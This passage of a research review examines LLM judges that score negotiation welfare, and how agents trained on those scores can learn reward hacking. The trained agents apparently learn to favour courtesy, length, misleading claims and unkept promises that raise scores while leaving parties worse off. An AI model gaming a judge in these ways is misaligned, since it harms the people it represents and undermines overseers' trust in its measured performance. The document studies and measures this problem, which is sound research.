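### Predicting life satisfaction in 64 countries

A model can treat every identity alike and still be less accurate about some people. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) used survey profiles of 1,000 people from each of 64 countries. Each profile included the person's country, income, health, employment and sense of freedom. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B predicted how satisfied each person was with their life, and the researchers compared each prediction with the person's own answer.

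The models' average error ranged from 1.57 points for GPT and Llama to 1.80 for Gemma, on a scale from 0 to 10. Ordinary linear regression had an average error of 1.37. Gemma's error was 0.43 points (31%) larger, a gap the researchers say is about as large as the effect of losing a job or getting married. The regression had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to the answers of 80% of the people and tested it on the rest. The language models saw no answers, as is usual for a judge reading a transcript.

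The models underestimated the differences between countries. After adjusting for income, health and other personal circumstances, the researchers found that countries' average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 point above it. The models typically predicted differences from the United States of no more than half a point. They overestimated satisfaction in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya, and underestimated it in Latin American countries such as Mexico and Colombia. Errors were generally larger for countries with lower incomes and less internet access, probably because the models had seen less text about them during training.

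When the models directly estimate people's self-reported welfare, their errors differ by country. If an Ethiopian and a Mexican had similar profiles, the models would tend to rate the Ethiopian too high and the Mexican too low. A mediator trying to help the worse-off person might then choose the wrong one.

An identity swap would not reveal this problem. If researchers changed "Ethiopia" to "Mexico" in a profile, the prediction would barely move, and the model would look unbiased even though it was wrong about both people because it gave too little weight to where they lived. To learn whether a judge responds correctly to identity, researchers need to compare its predictions with people's own reports, because a swap shows only whether it responds.

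Missing information explains part of the error. When the researchers told Claude in an added sentence that life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa is typically lower than in most other regions, its errors there fell substantially. But its predictions for other regions also changed, even though the sentence gave no figures for them.

The models were also least accurate about the people who were worst off, those who rated their lives at 4 or below. Errors rose again for those who answered 10. Regression had the same weakness to a lesser degree. As with silent parties, estimates that tend towards the average understate the worst losses, which matters most to a mediator who chooses by the lowest score.

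These models were older, and they read lists of facts instead of conversations. A judge might learn more from a transcript about how someone feels about a particular deal, but it would usually learn much less about that person's health, income and general circumstances. The study therefore doesn't show how accurately a current judge would score people from different countries after a negotiation.

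### Buyers, sellers and AI agents

No published test appears to swap the roles of buyer and seller, or the labels "human" and "AI", and measure the change in welfare scores. Swapping roles is difficult because it usually changes the events too. In the basketball jersey dispute, only the buyer has a disappointed nephew, so exchanging the parties' names would create a different case.

Simple haggling can avoid this problem. In the camera negotiation that ended at $480, the buyer gained $20 and the seller gained $80. Researchers could write a second negotiation that ends at $420, so that the buyer gains $80 and the seller $20, and match the two sides' arguments and concessions as closely as possible. A judge with no preference for either role should give the buyer in one negotiation the same score as the seller in the other.

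Relabeling a party as an AI is easy, but the effect on the score is harder to interpret. Camper B could be described as a person or as an AI agent with the same instructions, with every message unchanged. If the judge is estimating payoffs, B has 23 points in both cases and any change in the score is an error. If the judge is estimating how B feels, it may have good reason to answer differently, since it is disputed whether an AI agent feels anything. If the agent is bargaining for a human user, the judge also has to be told whether to score the agent or the user. Researchers would need to settle these questions in the scoring instructions before they could call a difference between the two labels a bias.

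## Agents trained on a judge's scores

When a developer trains an agent on a judge's scores, the judge's errors can change how the agent behaves. *Reward hacking* means raising the score an agent is trained on without achieving what the score was meant to measure. It doesn't require intent to cheat, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, even if it scored well only because the judge was wrong.

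### From score to reward

The agent, itself a language model, plays one party in a simulated conversation. A judge reads the transcript and scores that party. A program converts the score, or sometimes a combination of several scores, into a single number called the *reward*. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make high-reward replies more likely, and the cycle repeats over many conversations.

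The simplest algorithm keeps the highest-scoring transcripts and trains the agent to imitate them. *Reinforcement learning* can also learn from low scores. In a common version called GRPO, the agent writes several replies to the same message, and each reply gets an *advantage*:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for reply *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group of replies. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

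Suppose camper A's agent is about to settle on Deal 1, which gives A 19 points. It could instead give B the last unit of water and word the offer warmly, which would leave A with 15 points and add 3 units of courtesy. If the judge adds 2 points per unit of courtesy, it scores the plain reply at 19 and the warm one at 15 + 2 × 3 = 21. The agent therefore gets 2 more points of reward for a deal that leaves A 4 points worse off.

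If the agent writes two plain replies and two warm ones, the rewards are 19, 19, 21 and 21. Their mean is 20 and their standard deviation is 1, so the warm replies get an advantage of +1 and the plain ones −1. With A's true payoffs of 19, 19, 15 and 15, the plain replies would get +1 and the warm ones −1. The judge's error therefore trains the agent to write warm replies, which leave A worse off.

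A constant bias would do no harm here. If the judge added 5 points to every score it gave A's agent, the mean would also rise by 5 and the advantages would stay the same. Bias matters in training when it depends on the agent's behaviour, such as its courtesy or the length of its replies.

A judge's bias toward courteous replies can be hard to find before training. If untrained agents are seldom very courteous, the bias will affect few test transcripts, and the judge may look accurate. Training on the judge's scores then makes courteous replies more common, so the judge becomes less accurate as the agent's scores rise.

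### How people rated agents trained on GPT-4's scores

*SOTOPIA-π* (2024), an early study, compared a judge's scores with people's before and after training. It trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on social encounters like those in SOTOPIA. GPT-4 invented the scenarios and scored each character's goal completion from 0 to 10. Mistral-7B first learned to imitate highly rated conversations between two copies of GPT-4, a step called *behaviour cloning*. It then learned from the top fifth of its own conversations, a step called *self-reinforcement*. The study also tested each step alone.

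Each agent then had 28 conversations with GPT-3.5 in difficult scenarios. GPT-4 and human annotators scored how far the agent achieved its goal:

| Agent | GPT-4's score | People's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Behaviour cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Both | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 as the agent | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

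GPT-4 overrated the trained agents compared with human annotators. It scored the fully trained agent 2.46 points higher than the untrained one, while the annotators scored it only 1.40 points higher. GPT-4 also rated the fully trained agent almost equal to GPT-4 itself, while the annotators rated it nearly a point below GPT-4.

Training still seems to have helped, although the gain in human ratings narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Most of GPT-4's overrating appeared after behaviour cloning, possibly because the agent learned to sound like GPT-4 without becoming as good at reaching its goals. A preference for GPT-4's style can't explain all of the overrating, because GPT-4 overrated its own conversations by only 0.64 points.

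The correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores fell from 0.76 for the untrained agent to 0.58 for the fully trained one. With only 28 conversations per agent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 24% of the time. The human scores are also less certain than they look, because the researchers discarded ratings and collected new ones when two annotators strongly disagreed, for example by more than 5 points on goal completion. They did this for about 20% of the data.

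People also scored the agent's partner, GPT-3.5, whose goal score rose from 2.98 with the untrained agent to 5.55 with the fully trained one. The partner gained 2.57 points from the agent's training, while the agent gained only 1.40. The researchers suggest that the two sides were more likely to reach an agreement that satisfied both. The agent may also have learned to concede too much, since GPT-4 scored 5.25 in the same role while its partner scored 3.64.

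The pattern is similar for financial and material benefits, the SOTOPIA dimension closest to a payoff, which is scored from −5 to 5. After training, the agent's score rose from −0.18 to 0.36 when GPT-4 was the judge, but only from 0.09 to 0.18 when people were.

### Credit for single replies

A score for a whole conversation doesn't show which replies helped. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and decide how much every reply had contributed. The reward for reply *t* is

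*r*ₜ = *G* × *a*ₜ

where *G* is the score for the conversation and *a*ₜ, between 0 and 1, is the reply's contribution. In a conversation that scored 9, a reply with a contribution of two thirds would earn 6 points, and an irrelevant remark would earn nothing.

Yu and colleagues calculated such rewards for goal completion, the relationship, and knowledge gained, rescaled each from 0 to 1, and averaged them. Because the rest of the conversation hasn't happened yet during training, they trained a second model, a *reward model*, to predict each reply's reward from the conversation so far. The agent, based on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 replies at a time, and GRPO made the ones with the highest predicted rewards more likely.

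The trained agent did better when GPT-4o read the whole conversation before assigning credit. It then scored 7.81 for goal completion in the hard scenarios. When GPT-4o assigned credit without seeing what happened next, the agent scored 6.69, slightly worse than an agent that had only imitated GPT-4o (6.76). Four people also assigned credit in 20 conversations. Their judgments correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.64 to 0.77, and with one another's at 0.72 to 0.93.

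But a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better outcome, as Yu and colleagues note. Under their formula, a lie that helped win a conversation scored at 9 could earn as much reward as an honest argument. The reward would discourage the lie only if the lie lowered one of the three scores.

A reward based on several dimensions still leaves out others, such as keeping secrets. Across all 90 scenarios, the average score for keeping secrets fell from −0.09 for the agent that had only imitated GPT-4o to −0.61 for the one trained on all three rewards. It fell to −1.31 when the researchers doubled the weight on goal completion. These losses are small on a scale from −10 to 0, but a party whose agent reveals a secret may be worse off in a way the reward does not measure.

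### Why judges can agree and still be wrong

Yu and colleagues looked for reward hacking by changing the judge, changing the partner and asking people. With each of the five judges and each of the five partners, the trained agent beat the agent that had only imitated GPT-4o. The gain was only 0.17 points when the partner was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o scored every conversation in the partner test, so that test could not reveal flaws in GPT-4o's judgment.

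The human ratings give a less reassuring picture. The table compares two agents, one trained only on the goal reward and the other on all three rewards:

| Who scored goal completion | Goal reward only | Three rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.21 | 7.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 7.35 | 8.25 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.49 | 7.35 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.05 | 7.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.49 | 8.05 | 0.56 |
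| People | 5.80 | 5.89 | 0.09 |

All five judges scored the agent clearly higher when it was trained with the two extra rewards, but people scored it almost the same. Yu and colleagues conclude that their agent's gains did not come from reward hacking. The human ratings support a gain over the *SOTOPIA-π* method (0.48 points, compared with 0.97 in GPT-4o's ratings), but they provide little support for a further gain from the two extra rewards.

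People rated only 28 conversations per agent, and the models' averages appear to come from a larger set. If goal scores typically vary by 2.5 points between conversations, the margin of error on the difference between the two agents' human scores is about 1.3 points, so people might see a gain of 0.6 in a larger sample. GPT-4o's scores also correlated more strongly with people's for the agent trained on three rewards (0.87) than for the one trained on goals alone (0.75). That is a good sign, but GPT-4o's average was still 1.92 points above people's for the three-reward agent and 1.41 points above for the goals-only agent.

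The courtesy example shows how several judges could make the same mistake. Suppose three judges add 1.5, 2 and 3 points per unit of courtesy. They would score the warm reply 0.5, 2 and 5 points higher, even though it leaves A 4 points worse off. Any other judge that adds more than 4/3 of a point per unit would also score it higher. Changing the judge can therefore reveal a bias that only one model has, but not one that all the judges share.

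Judges are known to favour longer text, and the judges in this study may share that bias. The agent that had only imitated GPT-4o averaged 37 words per reply, the one trained on goals 52, and the one trained on all three rewards 77. Yu and colleagues reasonably cite the longer replies as evidence that training had not reduced the agent to short, repetitive answers, but the extra words may also have raised the scores. To test this, the researchers could have the judges score shortened versions of the replies that make the same offers.

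### One model in every role

In the studies so far, the agent learned from other models' conversations or from a filtered set of its own. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a single model play every participant in a live conversation and learn from all of them at once, a method they call OMAR. Each copy of the model is given its own role and goal. All the copies reply at the same time, and their replies are added to the shared conversation before the next turn.

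At the end, GPT-5 scores each participant on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions, and the combined score becomes that participant's reward. If the combined score is a simple sum, its maximum is 40 points, of which goal completion, the relationship and finances account for 20. The other 20 come from sounding believable and gaining knowledge, which have less to do with how well off the participant is.

Because the two characters often have opposing goals, their scores can't both keep rising. Jiang and colleagues therefore had the trained model talk with its untrained version and compared the two. The scores came from GPT-5-Chat, which is from the same family as the model that supplied the training rewards. It gave the trained model moderately higher scores on the dimensions used in training, and the gains were larger on dimensions not used in training, such as seeking compromise. Jiang and colleagues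 suggest that the model learned to compromise partly because the judge gives higher scores for partial success.

Jiang and colleagues are unusually open about reward hacking. Most of what they describe is agents producing low-quality text, such as repeated instructions and mixed languages, rather than a judge misreading someone's welfare. These replies could still be rewarded because the reward arrived only at the end of the conversation, so a bad reply could share the credit for a good outcome. For example, if a five-turn conversation earns 10 points and credit shrinks by a tenth with each turn back from the end, a meaningless first reply would still get 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.6 points, before any correction for expected reward.

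The problem was worse in Werewolf, where the reward depended on which team won. One team always wins, however badly everyone plays, so poor replies from the winning side were rewarded. The game's rules determined who won, so the judge can't have caused this by misjudging the players' outcomes.

Jiang and colleagues reduced the problem in three ways. They first trained the model on good examples, including games between human experts. They also had GPT-5 check every reply, and removed the reward from any that sounded unnatural, were badly formatted or showed no reasoning. They stopped training when too many replies failed the check or the model's output grew more random. Without these measures, training easily failed. But the check would not catch a fluent, well-reasoned reply that left a party worse off and still got a high score from the judge.

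### Promises the judge can't check

An example from Jiang and colleagues shows a limit that even an unbiased judge would face. Alex wants fried chicken tonight, and Sam is trying to eat healthily. The model, playing Alex, proposes chicken tonight and promises a trip to a salad bar tomorrow. Jiang and colleagues call this *strategic commitment*, the use of promises to win cooperation now.

The transcript ends before tomorrow comes. Suppose the fried chicken costs Sam 3 points of welfare and the salad bar would be worth 4. Sam ends up 1 point better off if Alex keeps the promise and 3 points worse off if Alex doesn't. If *p* is the probability that Alex keeps it, Sam's expected change in welfare is

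−3 + 4*p*

so Sam benefits on average only if *p* is above 75%. The same words on the page are compatible with either outcome. A judge that takes the promise at face value would report a gain of 1 point in both cases.

Training makes this more serious because the simulation ends and the judge awards the points without the agent ever having to keep its promise. An empty promise therefore earns the same reward as an honest one. If promises raise the scores, the agent will learn to make more of them, whether or not it would keep them.

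This problem affects many real agreements, including promises to deliver goods, pay later or change one's behaviour. In another example, an apple seller offers a lower price for a bulk purchase and promises to arrange delivery. A judge with both parties' values could calculate the gains from the price, but would still have to assume that the apples arrive. To test the promises, researchers would need to continue the simulation to the next day and score the parties again after seeing what the agent did.

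### A score for every turn

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, combined rewards during a conversation with a reward at the end. After each reply, a model writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each of six aspects: progress towards the goal, strategy, handling of the relationship, consistency with the character, coherence, and overall quality. The score for each aspect is the share of its criteria that the reply passes. The model also sets the weight of each aspect, favouring rapport early on and the goal in the middle. The reward for each reply is 0.3 times the weighted score, and the outcome score is added on the last turn.

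To assign credit, a separate network estimates how much reward the rest of the conversation will bring. The basic signal for turn *t* is

δₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*V*ₜ₊₁ − *V*ₜ

where *r*ₜ is the turn's own reward, *V*ₜ and *V*ₜ₊₁ are the expected future rewards before and after the turn, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 1, a reply earns 0.2, and it raises the expected future reward from 0.4 to 0.7. Its signal is 0.2 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the agent becomes more likely to reply that way. This lets a reply earn credit for making later success more likely. But the network learns its expectations from the same scores, so it would also learn to expect rewards for whatever the judge overrates.

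The scoring instructions warn the model not to confuse the other person's approval with progress towards the agent's goal, and note that pleasing the other person can set the goal back. They still reward good handling of the relationship as a separate quality, so whether courtesy can outweigh a concession depends on how the two are weighted.

Frequent rewards also introduce the risk of rewarding an agent for delay. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and there is no discounting. An agent that averages 0.8 on the six qualities earns 0.24 per turn. If it succeeds in 5 turns, it earns 5 × 0.24 + 1 = 2.2. If it talks pleasantly for 12 turns and fails, it earns 12 × 0.24 = 2.88. This calculation doesn't show whether the trained agents delayed.

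The method worked, according to the judges' scores. The researchers put the results from four sets of scenarios on a common scale and found that the share of goals achieved rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points. They also compared the automatic scores with people's scores for 100 conversations. The correlation was 0.82 for scores of single turns, 0.93 for goal achievement and 0.95 for the change in the relationship.

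The correlation for goal achievement is higher than any in the *SOTOPIA-π* study, where the highest was 0.86. The judge also scores goals only as 0 or 1, which leaves less room for a constant gap. However, the audit gives one correlation for all its conversations, not separate figures for trained and untrained agents, so it can't show whether the judge became more generous as training went on. Wang and colleagues list excessive compromise among their agents' remaining weaknesses.

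Agreement about goals also doesn't show how well off anyone is. In one scenario, Ethan wants Benjamin to play a board game faster without spoiling their friendship. When the untrained agent plays Ethan, Benjamin proposes a one-minute limit and Ethan agrees. The judge gives Ethan 0 for his goal because the solution came from Benjamin. When the trained agent plays Ethan, he suggests a timer and accepts Benjamin's proposal of ninety seconds, and the judge gives him 1.

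On the agreed limits alone, Ethan did better in the conversation that scored 0, since one minute is faster than ninety seconds. The relationship score was the same in both. The judge had measured how much Ethan's own efforts contributed, which is useful for assessing an agent's skill but not Ethan's welfare. An agent trained on this score could learn to claim credit for solutions its user would have got anyway.

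The reward also leaves out the other party's goal. It includes how Benjamin feels about Ethan, but not whether Benjamin wanted more time to think. If Benjamin gave up something important and stayed friendly, the reward would not reflect his loss.

### Computed profits before and after training

*Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) provides the best evidence that training on a judge's scores can improve real outcomes. Its method, AMPO, trains agents to decide how much to reason before they reply. The reward depends on a model's rating of how far each reply advances the agent's goal.

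The researchers noticed early on that their agents were writing longer answers without improving their strategies, so they added a penalty for length. Without the penalty, average output per turn rose from 647 to 1,617 tokens, while the goal score in hard scenarios fell from 7.85 to 7.56. Rewarding each reply had apparently encouraged longer answers that didn't help the agent by the end of the conversation.

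Three people then compared AMPO's conversations with those of other trained agents and preferred AMPO's on goal completion, relationships and financial benefits. The researchers report no evidence of reward hacking. The study also reports results from other model judges, but those judges could share a bias with the first.

A further test did not depend on any judge's opinion. The researchers took agents trained on social scenarios and, without more training, had them bargain with GPT-4o in two games where a program can calculate the profits. One was a sale between a buyer and a seller, and the other was the ultimatum game. The table gives each side's average profit, with the partner's calculated by subtracting the agent's profit from the total:

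| Agent and game | Agent, before | Agent, after | Partner, before | Partner, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, sale | 11.90 | 17.94 | 1.97 | 6.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sale | 3.12 | 15.57 | 0.70 | 8.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ultimatum | 14.23 | 35.71 | 18.45 | 43.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ultimatum | 14.43 | 34.91 | 7.98 | 41.51 |

Both sides earned more after training in every case, so the agents had learned more than how to get high scores from a judge. Part of the gain probably came from reaching more agreements, since players who fail to agree in the ultimatum game get nothing. The partner gained more than the trained agent in that game, as in the human ratings for *SOTOPIA-π*, but the agent gained more in the sale.

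The agents' higher profits can't be attributed to the judge's scores alone, because the agents had also learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning before reinforcement learning, and the profit comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two steps. The comparison also doesn't measure how much the judge's errors reduced the parties' profits, because agents trained directly on profits might have earned even more.

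A higher profit at the end of training does not rule out reward hacking along the way. An agent could first learn to make better deals and later learn to exploit the judge, yet still earn more than it did at the start. To detect this, researchers would need to save the agent at several points during training, have each version play the same games, and record the judge's score and both parties' true payoffs. If the score kept rising after a party's payoff had started to fall, they would know when the agent had begun to exploit the judge and which party was losing as a result.

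## Tests of ways to make the judge fairer

Developers can try to reduce a judge's errors by changing the prompt, giving the judge different material or correcting its scores afterwards. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on judges that compare two texts, grade essays or decide complaints, so the results are only indirect evidence about welfare scores.

### Swapping the order and averaging

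Swapping the order of the parties and averaging the scores is meant to correct for position effects. The earlier judge, which added 5 points to whichever camper came first in the prompt, gave A 24 points and B 23 when A came first, and A 19 and B 28 when B came first. The averages are 21.5 for A and 25.5 for B. Both are 2.5 points too high, but B's 4-point lead is correct. If the judge had only named a winner each time, it would have picked each camper once, and the developer would have seen a tie.

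A judge that gives probabilities avoids this loss. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), judges predicted which of two answers a student would prefer. They made each comparison four times, once for each combination of answer order and A/B labelling. Suppose the log-odds in favour of one answer are *m*, plus or minus an order effect *p* and a label effect *l*. The four results average to *m*, because each effect is added twice and subtracted twice.

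Swapping the order of the two options still matters with recent models. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), models compared research ideas on three qualities. When the order changed, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its verdict in at least 89% of comparisons and Claude Opus 4.8 in at least 80%. The researchers then combined the verdicts from both orders, counting a pair as a tie if the two verdicts differed. After this step, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the opposite winner from a human annotator in 10% of comparisons, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 7%. Two human annotators chose opposite winners in 10%.

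Swapping the order of the parties can't remove a bias that depends on the party rather than its position. If a judge adds 2 points for a warm tone, the party with that tone gets them in both orders.

### Scoring each party separately

A judge that has to pick a winner may rely on irrelevant differences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), researchers told judges to assess only how well responses followed instructions, but in direct comparisons the judges favoured assertive, long-winded and sycophantic responses. When the judges scored each response separately, these features had little effect, and responses of equal quality often got the same score.

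Scoring two parties separately is harder than scoring two responses separately. The judge can't understand Camper A's deal without B's messages, so it would have to read the whole transcript each time and score one camper per call. B's complaints could still influence A's score. The two calls also need a common scale, or a 7 for A may not mean the same as a 7 for B.

Asking separate questions may also limit the *halo effect*, where a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges assess one criterion at a time for this reason. Models may be no more prone to the effect than people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in essay scoring, using a measure where zero means no halo effect. On one set of essays, the median was 0.19 for the LLM judges, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters.

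Scoring separately has its own position effect, because judges can favour scores at particular positions in the list of options. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) proposes listing five scores in ten orders, so that each score appears twice in each position.

### Retelling events in neutral words

Retelling a case neutrally is meant to reduce the effects of tone and narrator. The most thorough test is in *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), which studied decisions about consumer complaints against financial companies. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini rewrote complaints in styles associated with different ages, levels of education and social status. Those two models and a third, Jev, then assessed whether the complaints called for no action (0), a non-monetary remedy (1) or money (2).

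To make the decisions fairer, Priest had GPT-4o-mini first rewrite each complaint in one plain, polite, chronological style. The table shows the average gaps between styles for 500 complaints, each written in 36 versions. A positive number means the decisions favoured the older, college-educated or higher-status style. Jev gives a probability for each remedy instead of choosing one.

| Decision system and gap | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
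|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, education | +0.031 | +0.002 |
| GPT-4o-mini, social status | +0.024 | +0.003 |
| Jev, age | +0.015 | −0.012 |
| Jev, education | +0.008 | −0.007 |

Rewriting complaints in a neutral style removed most of GPT-4o-mini's gaps but reversed two of Jev's. A smaller repeat on 100 complaints was too imprecise to confirm GPT-4o-mini's improvement. Rewriting also didn't make individual decisions clearly more stable, perhaps because each rewrite was a new wording the system could react to. Using three neutral styles and taking a majority vote barely helped. With GPT-4o-mini, the chance that two versions of the same complaint would differ on whether to award money fell from 4.1% to 3.6%, within the margin of error.

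Rewriting can also change the facts. In 6.5% of the standardised complaints, at least one of two auditing models found a change that could affect the remedy.

Third-person retellings are not automatically neutral either. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's retellings contained no new evidence, but they changed over a quarter of verdicts and made the models' explanations sound more confident. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models rated a narrator's conduct from three viewpoints, with higher scores meaning less blame. One model gave 3.30 as the narrator, 1.82 as the opponent and 2.72 as a third person. Another gave 3.83, 2.28 and 2.71. The third-person score was closer to the narrator's in the first model and to the opponent's in the second.

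A retelling of two conflicting accounts should preserve the disagreement. In *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a model summarised Romanian and Turkish accounts of a historical battle. Its summaries scored 0.47 out of 1 for neutrality with an ordinary prompt, because the model often adopted one side's version, and 1.00 with a prompt to preserve the disagreement. The test covered only one event, but the approach would suit the jersey dispute, where the summary should report both claims about what was on the website. The summary would still lack any facts that both parties left out.

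### Calculating payoffs in code

A judge that never assigns the final score has fewer chances to distort it. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which evaluates agents in games, uses the judge only to turn text into structured information. The judge reads each record five times, and a program takes the median of its numbers and its most common labels. The program also rejects answers with missing fields or impossible values.

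For the campers, the judge would report who received which items, and a program would calculate each camper's score by multiplying the item counts by that camper's values. Current models usually extract clear terms accurately, and a judge that tends to add points for "thank you" could not do so because the program would calculate the score. Tone could still affect whether the judge treats a grudging "fine, take it" as an acceptance. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, one party must formally accept a complete contract with prices, deliveries and payments, which removes this ambiguity. But the program can count only what has a value in its table, so it would miss a broken promise or a humiliating exchange.

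### Supplying the parties' preferences

Giving the judge each party's stated preferences is meant to reduce its guessing about what they wanted. General background about a party is a weaker substitute. In *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge that read short profiles of people's listening habits identified 66% of the episodes that suited those people very badly. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, judges given background material did no better than always answering "liked", which was right two thirds of the time because the test paired each disliked output with two liked ones. Neither study gave the judge a person's stated priorities for a particular deal.

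Parties may also misstate their preferences if they know how the judge will use them. Suppose camper B tells the judge that food is worth 5 points a unit and firewood 3, when the reverse is true. The items still total 36 points, but B's share in Deal 1 appears to be worth 2 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 17 points instead of 23. B then seems worse off than A, who has 19, so a mediator trying to raise the lowest score would look for a deal that gave B more. Asking for preferences before the negotiation, as Hale and colleagues did, makes this harder because nobody yet knows which items they will receive.

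### Correcting scores against self-reports

If a judge consistently overrates one group, a developer can ask a random sample of the parties how they fared and subtract the average error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this method, called *prediction-powered inference*:

corrected average = judge's average − average of (judge's score − self-report) in the sample

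Each role needs its own correction. Suppose a judge's satisfaction scores average 4.0 out of 7 for buyers and 4.6 for sellers. A sample of 25 buyers and 25 sellers shows that the judge underrates buyers by 0.9 and overrates sellers by 0.1. The corrected averages are 4.9 for buyers and 4.5 for sellers, which puts buyers ahead. A single correction would add 0.4 to both averages and leave sellers ahead.

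The sample also has to be large enough. If the judge's errors typically vary by 1.2 points from person to person, the margin of error on the corrected gap is about 0.67 points, so this sample can't establish that buyers are ahead. About 120 people in each role would reduce the margin to 0.3. Smaller samples are sometimes enough, as a constructed example in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) shows. The judge in that example gave long texts higher scores, and its scores showed no benefit from a feature that made writing plainer and shorter. Fifteen human scores for each version revealed the benefit.

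Subtracting the average error also works for yes-or-no verdicts, but another correction uses how often the judge gets each answer right. If a judge recognises a share *q*₁ of satisfied parties and *q*₀ of dissatisfied ones, and the true share of satisfied parties is *θ*, it will report a share

*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀)

With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.7, a reported 66% means that 60% were truly satisfied. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a correction based on these two rates can remain unbiased even when the sample differs from the other cases, as long as the judge's two rates stay the same. The sample might differ, for example, because satisfied people are more likely to answer the survey.

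Subtracting a judge's average error corrects group averages but not individual scores. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, adjusted individual scores by fitting a straight line to 100 pairs of judge and reference scores for answers to questions. The line worked better than a more flexible method at that sample size, but it can't correct a curved pattern of errors, however much data is available. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects groups of cases separately, which raised accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on average. This method can correct only errors that follow a pattern in the information it receives, so it might miss a bias against sellers if the data don't identify them.

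Self-reports from AI agents are a poor substitute for those from people. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), agents and people rated their experience of negotiating with AI agents. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.54, so either set explained only about 29% of the variation in the other. Even a judge corrected to match people's reports perfectly would have missed the price differences in Project Deal.

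### What more judges can and cannot fix

Averaging the estimates of several judges can cancel out their independent errors. Suppose B is truly 4 points ahead of A, and each judge's estimate of the gap has an independent error of typically 6 points. The table shows how often the average estimate correctly puts B ahead, first with no shared bias, and then with every judge also scoring A 5 points too high and B 3 points too low.

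| Number of judges | No shared bias | Shared 8-point bias towards A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 88% | 12% |
| 9 | 98% | 2% |

With the shared bias, the judges rate A 4 points ahead on average. Adding judges reduces the random variation around that wrong answer, so the panel reaches it more often.

Real judges share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences were related, with the majority view of 100 people as the standard. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The number of independent judges that *k* judges are worth is

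*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation)

which gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. In one test, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. In another, the panel's advantage was just 0.2 percentage points.

Using different models as judges helps more than running one model repeatedly, but their errors are still not independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), repeated votes from Qwen3 models had correlations of at least 0.944, so nine votes provide barely more evidence than one.

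Better ways of combining judges' votes have had limited success. The methods Kohli tested recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. *CARE* (2026) models what the judges have in common and, according to Kohli, reduces errors by up to 25%. But if every judge favours one party by the same amount, their scores may look the same as if that party were better off, so researchers need payoffs or self-reports to tell the difference.

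### Debates between judges

Judges that discuss a case can influence each other. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven models from different providers decided whether pieces of code were correct. They were unanimous on only 25% of cases when they voted independently. After each saw the others' verdicts and short explanations, the disagreement almost disappeared. A mediator who saw only the final votes might mistake them for seven independent opinions.

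*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with a *meta-judge*, a model that reads other judges' verdicts and either picks one or writes its own. The judges compared pairs of answers to questions. In each of a debate's three rounds, a critic challenged the judge's verdict and the judge could revise it.

The researchers tested for four biases by changing the prompt and counting how many verdicts stayed the same. They reversed the order of the answers, made one answer longer, told the judge that most people preferred one answer, or asked the judge to reason through the question first. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3 on one set of questions. The model debated a copy of itself, then read the verdicts of four judges and wrote its own.

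| Change to the prompt | Single judge | One round of debate | Three rounds | Meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed order | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% | 82.5% |
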